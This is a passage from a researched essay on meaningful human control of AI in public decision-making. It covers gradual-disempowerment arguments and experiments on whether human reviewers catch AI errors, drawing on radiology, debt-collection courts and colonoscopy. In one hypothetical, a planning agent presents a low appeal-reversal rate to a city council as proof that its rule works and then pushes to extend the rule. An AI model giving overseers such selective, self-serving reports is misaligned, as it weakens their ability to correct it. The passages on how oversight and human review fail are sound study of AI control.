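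Many governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it meant, and it is still in use. In a statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross told states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Midway through that month's conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the convention could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

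Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied a theory that the idea of meaningful human control had lacked, and other researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars. They observe that a person "in the loop" may control nothing that matters. An operator who launches an attack by reflexively pressing a button whenever a light goes on helps cause the attack but has no basis for judging it. They also argue that delegation does not automatically end responsibility. They adapt a philosophical account in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A machine can be part of that process if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

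Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts those reasons depend on. It has to do so across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never occur. A weapon that checks for children near a target has to detect them when they are there and report none when there are none. If their presence gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the weapon has to call it off. The software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture fails this requirement, however many pictures it sorts correctly.

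Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may justly blame her for those effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who was in no state to avoid the crash but had chosen to drink. A pilot who relies on collision-avoidance software should therefore check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers should make that check possible.

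Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator should decide on every attack shortly before it happens, while others think commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before launch. A benefits agency faces much the same choice between having someone look at each refusal and putting someone in charge of the system that issues them. The definition also doesn't require the system's goals to be good. The reasons the system tracks may be those of designers or legislators, so software that carries out a cruel law can be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and call such control necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

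### A refusal by four agents

In the housing-support example, a chain of four AI agents refuses a claim after one of them matches the claimant's name to a payroll record. Suppose that agent picks the record of another woman with the same name.

The chain fails to track the facts because it used somebody else's wages, and would have refused the claimant even if she had earned nothing all year. Yet three of the four agents responded correctly to what they received, so an agency that tested them one by one might conclude that nearly everything worked.

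Review on request can restore tracking for this claimant. Once she explains that she has never worked for that employer, a reviewer with the authority to restart the payment can make the result depend on her real income. Her review doesn't help the next person with a common name who doesn't appeal, because a system that corrects errors only after complaints tracks only the circumstances of people who complain.

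Tracking can also fail when agents follow instructions that don't serve the law's purpose. Suppose the legislature created the benefit to keep people housed through short spells without work, but the agency told its agents to minimise overpayments. The agents would refuse claims whenever a record was doubtful. Each refusal might be defensible, but together they would defeat the law's purpose. A reviewer might notice this after a few dozen files, but her job is to change individual results, and she usually can't change the instruction that produced them.

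The tracing condition is even harder to meet. The engineers who built the matching agent may know how often it confuses two people, and a manager at the agency may know what happens to a family whose payment stops, but the condition fails if nobody is in a position to know both. Adding a reviewer does not help much. She can answer for her own decision, but she came in after the refusal and may know nothing about the matching agent's error rate. A manager who had tested the whole chain, knew how often it went wrong and accepted the blame could satisfy the condition even if the agency offered no review.

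The legal standard of meaningful human involvement concerns one decision, whereas meaningful human control concerns the system that makes all of them. An agency can therefore offer excellent review without having such control, or have control without offering review. Requiring only one knowledgeable person is a rather low bar for a public service, though, because the agency may lose meaningful human control if that person resigns, even with no change in its software.

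### The argument for gradual disempowerment

All of this assumes that somebody still has the power to set a system's goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity as a whole could lose that power even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest is that the institutions need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need workers and customers, even without any goodwill towards them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this dependence is a large part of why institutions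 serve people well, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

The first of the argument's four steps is competitive replacement. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them at will without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. A company that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that doesn't. People who expect AI to take over an occupation also stop training for it, which speeds up the replacement by leaving employers with fewer people to hire. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process in which every sensible decision to save time or money makes the next one harder to avoid. It compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous harm.

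In the second step, institutions stop depending on human participation. The state is the clearest example. Governments that needed skilled workers paid for schools, and governments that needed taxes and soldiers had reason to extend political rights. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, Kulveit and colleagues expect other states to gradually become less responsive too. Even a dictator now needs police officers who are willing to obey, and they sometimes refuse, whereas automated police that worked as their owner intended would not refuse.

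The third step is weaker feedback. Officials soften the law, question it or occasionally decline to apply it. If AI drafts the legislation, interprets it and decides cases, fewer people will be in a position to do any of these things. The rules may also become too complicated for anyone to handle without an AI adviser. Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight boards and elections to continue in such a state but to matter less, and they warn that any human review of its decisions may depend on yet more AI. A right of appeal could easily survive, and citizens might use it often and win.

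Losses of human influence in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, much as tobacco companies once did. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence. In the worst, their work is no longer needed and they cannot afford land, energy or food.

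These steps do not all have the same support.

| Step | What supports it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people | Competition, and the low cost of copying software | AI becomes the better bargain in almost every role, including oversight |
| States stop needing citizens | The history of taxation and schooling, and the record of oil states | Established democracies would follow the same pattern |
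| Feedback weakens | The known influence of officials, workers and soldiers | Courts, votes and protest do not make up the loss |
| Effects reinforce each other | Past lobbying and propaganda | The forces that slow the process are weaker than those that speed it up |
| The loss is permanent | The rising cost of reversal | No later reform or revolt succeeds |

The first step looks considerably stronger in late 2026 than it did when the paper appeared in January 2025. The comparison with oil states is weaker. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway is not a real test of the argument.

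### When human judgment becomes the bottleneck

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a more specific scenario for public institutions, set in a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic events to the top of every official's agenda. Agencies respond to one crisis after another, and human deliberation starts to seem too slow, so they bypass it. The people they bypass get less practice, so their judgment gets worse, which makes it more reasonable to bypass them again. Eventually these people cannot contest the AI's recommendations even when they want to.

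People keep the formal authority to vote, pass budgets and sign decisions, but the real choices happen earlier, in the systems that write the recommendations. An agency may cut its reviewers because they are expensive, but in Sahoo's account each cut also helps to justify the next one.

Sahoo puts the process into an equation. Let C be people's capacity to contest AI decisions, and D the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Next year's capacity is

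C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

if people do not use their capacity this year. If they do use it, the 0.09 disappears. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year. In the simulations, institutions pass a point of no return after about 18 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions, along with a rule that directs attention to high-impact problems, postpones that point to about 25 years but does not prevent it.

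This last result follows from the way the equation is built. It has no term for anything that could raise C, such as training, recruitment or a scandal that prompts the legislature to act, so capacity can only stay level or fall. The rates of 8% and 9% are also rough, since they draw on studies of subjects as different as outsourced manufacturing and individual memory. With lower rates of 3% and 2%, the point of no return moves to between 40 and 50 years.

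Sahoo's model is best read as a precise statement of a worry, because the historical evidence for it is weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes the first figure as about 86% of all federal spending. The percentage cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Most of the period also came before agencies had delegated much to AI.

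Sahoo argues that channels for contesting decisions, which would include human-review rights, can worsen the loss of human influence through "legitimacy laundering". People see that an agency accepts complaints and appears to consider them, so they tolerate more delegation, without noticing that AI systems examine the complaints and hardly any succeed. This is plausible, and an outsider could check for it by asking who decides the appeals and how many succeed. Sahoo also treats a falling number of challenges as a sign that people are losing capacity, which it might be, but the number could also fall because fewer decisions are wrong.

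### What an individual right can preserve

Review rights slow the process even in Sahoo's pessimistic equation. If hearing appeals counts as using the capacity to contest, it prevents the 9% annual loss from disuse. After ten years of full delegation, an institution that kept hearing appeals would have 43% of its original capacity, compared with 16% for one that stopped.

A right to human review can help preserve human influence in several practical ways. An agency that must hear appeals has to employ people who can decide a case, although they may lose some of their skill if they do little else. It also has to keep records that reviewers can read. Appeals keep the public in the habit of objecting, and people who have successfully challenged a parking fine may be readier to challenge something more important. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, reviewers are among the last officials still involved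 in applying the law.

But the right to human review works one case at a time, and only for people whom a decision visibly affects. Much of what a government does doesn't visibly affect any particular person. If an AI system plans a city's maintenance budget and the lifts in one district slowly fall apart, no resident has received a refusal that a human could review. The same is true of decisions about where to send inspectors, which company gets a contract, or how to word a bill.

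The right to human review also does not change the system's objectives. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control always depends on who has it and at what level. An appeal can help a claimant achieve her own goal within the existing rules, but it gives her no part in setting them. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control in this sense to AI far less capable than the systems in most disaster scenarios, and that this has long been possible.

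One exception is that a court case can overturn a rule for everyone, as the challenge to Britain's employment tribunal fees did. But the claimant was a trade union with members, lawyers and money, and an individual who had lost £390 would probably not have got so far alone.

Individuals may also stop exercising their right to human review effectively. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes individual disempowerment from structural disempowerment. Someone who lets an AI adviser decide whether to appeal is not necessarily disempowered, because relying on good advice is often sensible, but she is if the adviser leaves her with a false picture of her case or a view of what matters that isn't really hers. The paper suggests that if people who rely on AI this way are more productive than those who don't, competition could spread the individual problem through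 the whole economy.

### A city that honours every appeal

Imagine a city where 300 caseworkers decide 100,000 claims for housing support a year. The city hands these decisions to AI agents and keeps 30 of the caseworkers as reviewers. Anyone refused support gets a clear explanation and, on request, a human review within two weeks. To make the case as favourable as possible, suppose the reviewers have full authority and never make a mistake.

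The city council then asks for ways to cut the scheme's cost by 5%. A planning agent offers three options and recommends the one that would judge claimants by their average earnings over the past year instead of the past month. It forecasts a large saving and few successful appeals. The council no longer employs anyone who could work out a fourth option, and it approves the recommendation.

As a result, 4,000 people who have recently lost their jobs no longer qualify, and 1,500 of them appeal. The reviewers read every file carefully, find that the agents averaged the earnings wrongly in 60 cases, and correct all 60. The other 1,440 people receive letters correctly confirming that they earned too much last spring.

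The planning agent reports the 4% reversal rate to the council as evidence that the new rule works well. The next year, it recommends extending the rule to cover help with heating bills. The city has heard every appeal, and the reviewers have always correctly answered the narrow question of whether the agents applied the rules.

The 300 old caseworkers would have applied the rule too, but they would have spent their days explaining it to claimants who had just lost their jobs. Some would have complained to a manager, their union or a councillor they knew, and a few would have stretched the rules. None of this was in anyone's job description, and the city did not think to replace it. The city's appeal system works better than before, but the public has less influence over the housing scheme.

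The example shows only that this combination is possible. The council could still reject the recommendation, hire an analyst or lose the next election. If voters are angry enough about the new rule, they may get it repealed within a year.

### Objections to the gradual story

People would probably fight back against a gradual loss of influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss leave this out, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. Citizens appear in them as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose their jobs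 to be better organised than the textile workers were.

He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and early choices about technology and law tend to last. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths, with sudden breaks where people react to what they think is coming.

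The legal record supports Jedlička on this point. Brazil removed the human reviewer in 2019, whereas the EU gave platform workers a stronger right to one in 2024. His criticism about restraint is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and they explain why each remedy could backfire. They also discuss revolt but expect AI surveillance to prevent it, which is a large assumption to make in a paragraph or two. The historical examples do not clearly favour Jedlička either, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance makes the outcome less predictable, but it does not ensure a good one.

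*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises a different objection, about the standard of proof. People routinely delegate decisions to doctors, civil servants and elected representatives while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose that ability and have no realistic way to recover it. Someone who predicts this has to explain why recovery would fail. Evidence of growing dependence is not enough, and even a long period without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

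This is a good corrective to arguments that count every automated task as a loss of human power. It also suggests checking whether people can still revoke a delegation in practice, because the legal power to revoke can outlast the ability to use it. The city can legally cancel its contract for the housing agents at any time. But its former caseworkers handled about 333 claims each per year, so the 30 who remain could process only about 10,000 of the 100,000. If the council switched the agents off tomorrow, nine in ten claimants would be left waiting, and everyone involved knows this, including the company that sells the agents.

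### Control over the whole system

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and they call such limits "stopgaps". Most human-review rights belong to this category. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind one that drops them. Countries have failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a weapons ban, which is a discouraging sign that they may not solve this problem together.

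Stopgaps can still delay the loss of human influence, and a single city can adopt some forms of collective control. Public auditors could examine the agents' objective as well as their error rate, and publish what the agents are instructed to minimise, who chose that goal and which alternatives the council saw. They could also test tracking directly by submitting invented claims that differ in one detail. If a claimant who lost her job last week gets the same answer as one who is still working, the system is not responding to a fact that most people would consider important.

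A power to suspend the system would do more, if someone could use it without stopping everyone's rent. One way to make the threat of suspension credible is to have people decide a random 5% of claims from scratch, which would take about 15 caseworkers in the imagined city. These caseworkers would stay in practice and could train others in an emergency, and their results would show where the agents had made mistakes. They could not replace the agents overnight, but the council could build on their work to phase the agents out in an orderly way.

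Sahoo would protect this sort of spending by requiring a supermajority to change its budgets. Sahoo would also reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation, even if AI would decide them better, because people lose the ability to govern if they never do it. Sahoo acknowledges that this would make government slower and sometimes worse. A legislature would accept that more easily for a housing budget than for an epidemic. Hendrycks and colleagues are more selective. Writing about military systems, they warn that human approval can become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They would require explicit approval for the gravest actions and care less about individual approval of minor ones.

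They also suggest giving every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease. The aim is to recreate the leverage workers have because they can withhold their labour. One key would give its holder about as much leverage as one worker has by striking alone, so people would still need something like a union. A government that issued the keys might also find a way to cancel them.

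Collective control also fails some people. A majority may accept a rule that ruins a few hundred people, and an audit that finds the system 99.5% accurate does not help someone in the remaining 0.5%. Individual review is still the better remedy for that person. Individual review and collective control could also support each other. In the imagined city, 1,440 people lost their appeals for the same reason, but the council saw only a low reversal rate. If reviewers had to record what each unsuccessful appellant objected to, and 500 objections to one rule forced a public vote on it, the averaging rule would have been back before the council within months. The city would have to count each person only once, since one person's agent could write 500 objections in a few hours.

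## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Unlike the reviewers in the imagined city, real reviewers make mistakes, so the third test of a human-review right depends on whether they correct more errors than they add. A typical experiment gives people a task, shows some of them an AI system's answer, and compares the two groups. The more useful experiments also test the AI alone, which shows whether reviewers improve its decisions or make them worse.

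### Early results

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in software that advises doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

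Experience helped, but even the most experienced reviewers misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong. The AI product was fictional, and few hospitals would buy one that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often they get it.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 policies from around the world with this kind of evidence and concluded that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also thought they could do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets it blame the employee who failed to catch the fault. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before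 they use an algorithm. The oversight rules described earlier mostly require trained people with authority, which is easier to document than whether those people catch errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest early evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

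The averages combine two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. With bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

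This counts against human review of capable systems, because a reviewer adds most where the system is weak. Results may have been improving at the time, though, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

People can also fail by trusting a good system too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model while they diagnosed up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

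### Newer models and planted errors

The same pattern appears in research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool the studies, and by late October it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

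That estimate is slightly worse than the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not evidence that people are becoming less useful. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, many of the models tested are probably weaker than the ones institutions use now. If stronger models widen the gap between AI and people, the earlier results suggest that human involvement will reduce accuracy more.

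Some recent experiments plant errors in an AI system's work to see whether professionals find them. Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians in 2025. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants dealt inadequately with each error, so only about a quarter to a third caught any given one.

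*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas AI models that check clinical notes are especially bad at noticing what is missing. The physicians and the models did different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, it would matter in a benefits office, where the fault in a refusal is often an omission.

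Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, so the gap in scores appeared even though about 30% never saw its recommendations.

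The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment that does make that comparison. In a simulated diagnosis task, wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without AI.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

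All of these experiments test how AI affects human judgment. For an agency with a queue of appeals, the more practical question is whether AI can help reviewers work faster without leading them to approve its output without scrutiny. The best evidence on this comes from debt collection.

When someone sued over a debt fails to respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and have about four minutes for each, and the average file is 55 pages long.

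Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases won by companies that buy old debts. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. The judgment should have been smaller in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. Before any AI was introduced, the court's human reviewers had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had major defects.

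The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a model that is now old, to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the company has proved who owned the debt at each stage. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the relevant quotes or tables in the file.

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Random assignment determined which students could use the assistant. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three research assistants who had checked it independently. The published comparison uses 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it.

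| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
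| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

With the assistant, students were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement, which removed nearly half of their mistakes. They were also 26% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They caught most of the assistant's errors, so they weren't simply copying its recommendations. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant.

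The students still missed half of the faulty chains of ownership, with or without the assistant, though only six files had one. Checking ownership takes more reasoning than looking up a date, and the assistant saved less time on it. Students with the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint, so some of them must have overruled correct recommendations. Assisted students also accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

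False alarms were more common than missed defects. Eleven of the 204 files had a major defect. Unaided students rejected eight of those, along with about 35 of the 193 files without one. Students with the assistant rejected nine of the defective files and about 17 of the others. By the break-even reasoning in the cost model, even assisted review is worthwhile only if a wrongful judgment is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. That seems easy to accept, since a wrongful judgment can mean losing part of one's wages, while a wrongful rejection means that a company has to file again.

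If the seven checks account for nearly all of the work, an unaided student needed about 5.8 minutes per case and an assisted one about 4.3. Over the court's 30,000 cases a year, the assistant would save roughly 750 hours compared with doing the same checks unaided. The court's staff already spend only four minutes per case, however, so the assistant would not save money compared with today. It would make the court's hasty review much more careful at about the same cost.

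Some of the improvement might not require AI. Unaided students with a checklist and up to ten minutes rejected 73% of the files with major defects, whereas the court rejected none of the six such files in its sample. The comparison is unfair to the court because the students had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching them, but a checklist is very cheap.

AI can therefore make human review cheaper without making it a formality, at least when the reviewer can check an answer faster than she could find it, as with a highlighted date on page 41. But the assistant alone was already about 93% accurate on these checks. Adding a student avoided roughly one more mistaken answer in every 14 cases, or one per hour of her time. At the cost model's assumed $30 per half hour, each avoided mistake cost about $60, and many of the mistakes were technicalities. With a better model than GPT-4.1,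 she would probably have fewer mistakes to catch.

### When errors become rare

People get worse at finding mistakes as mistakes become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it has proved hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the chance of missing a target rises steeply as targets become rare, and that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff as well as in students in a laboratory. Targets are rare in breast cancer screening, where only three to five of every thousand cases are cancers, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*.

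Research on complacency supports the same conclusion. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises findings that people who monitor a highly reliable machine check it less as its failure rate falls. This is often a sensible use of attention, as when people trust a pocket calculator without rechecking its answers. But it means that an agency that measured its reviewers' ability to correct errors when the system was poor should not expect that ability to stay the same when the system is good.

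The effect should be stronger for required human involvement than for review on request. At Anna's benefits agency, an official who had to approve every refusal would see a wrong one about once in 80 files. At the appeal rates assumed earlier, about one appeal in six concerns a wrong refusal, which should be enough to keep a reviewer interested. If the system becomes ten times as accurate and people appeal at the same rates, that share falls to about one in 54.

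In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to distinguish lies from truthful statements with the help of a model. They were right 57% of the time with a poor model and 76% of the time with a model that was right 90% of the time. The better model improved their judgments, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

In another experiment, a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately made imperfect. An agency could hardly justify buying worse software to keep its staff attentive, but the result suggests that people review AI output less carefully when the AI is more accurate.

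Very unreliable aids are not much use either, although researchers disagree about how unreliable an aid must be to do harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse than with no aid. But in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searching cluttered images for a letter T benefited even when the boxes marking its position were right only half the time. They could check a box at a glance, much as the law students could check a highlighted date.

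Reviewers also have trouble noticing when a reliable system stops being reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked through four blocks of cases while the system's recommendations got worse. Only six reported noticing afterwards, so an agency that relied on its reviewers to report a failing system would have heard from few of them. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. The physicians' average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

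Even when people review only the cases about which the system is unsure, as under the deferral rules in the cost model, they may miss its errors if they see its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them considerably when the model was right, but gave no meaningful improvement when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not, so their review was often not an independent second opinion.

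### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer's skill may also decline if AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy doctors by Budzyń and colleagues. HMP Global Learning Network reports that before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. After they had used AI regularly, the figure for examinations without it was 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

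The observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed in between. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%,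 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The trial had the advantage of being prospective, but it was not randomised either, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss or gain of skill. An editorial on a third colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also presents that study's evidence as a good sign.

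Evidence from colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to casework. A doctor who uses AI to spot polyps still performs the whole examination and looks at the same screen. A caseworker whose agency automates first decisions stops making them, so her skills could fade faster. But she might maintain them by regularly hearing appeals. For now, skill loss is a plausible risk supported by one worrying observational result. An agency could check for it by occasionally having its reviewers decide cases without AI.

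### Twelve assumptions and some remedies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two are that a system will only encounter conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that the person knows what to do, is able to do it, and has intentions that suit the role.

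The other seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Institutions assume that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that supervisors have the authority to disagree with the system and a workable way to override it. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

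The EDPS uses Poland's employment offices to show how hard it can be to override a system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm there sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes, so better judgment by the advisers would not have helped much.

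The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. A reviewer who works for the institution that issued a refusal may also put its interests first.

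The evidence for several popular remedies is uneven. Tan and colleagues recommended having people judge before they see the AI's answer, which should make them less likely to anchor on it, and the EDPS gives the same advice. The experiment with the failing diagnostic system tested this remedy with 48 physicians. Of the 24 who made their own assessment first, only three noticed the system's decline, the same number as in the other group. The unaided performance of those who judged first stayed steady, but they became less confident in it. Judging first may still protect individual decisions, but it did not make the physicians good at monitoring the system.

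Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and did significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. But in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The kind of explanation probably matters. An argument for a refusal can persuade a reviewer even if it is false, but she can check the evidence herself if the explanation links to the payslip.

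Checking an AI agent's work is harder because the reviewer has to follow a sequence of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies and found that people reading the usual log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. They designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that judged the interface only by speed and staff satisfaction would not notice that accuracy had barely improved.

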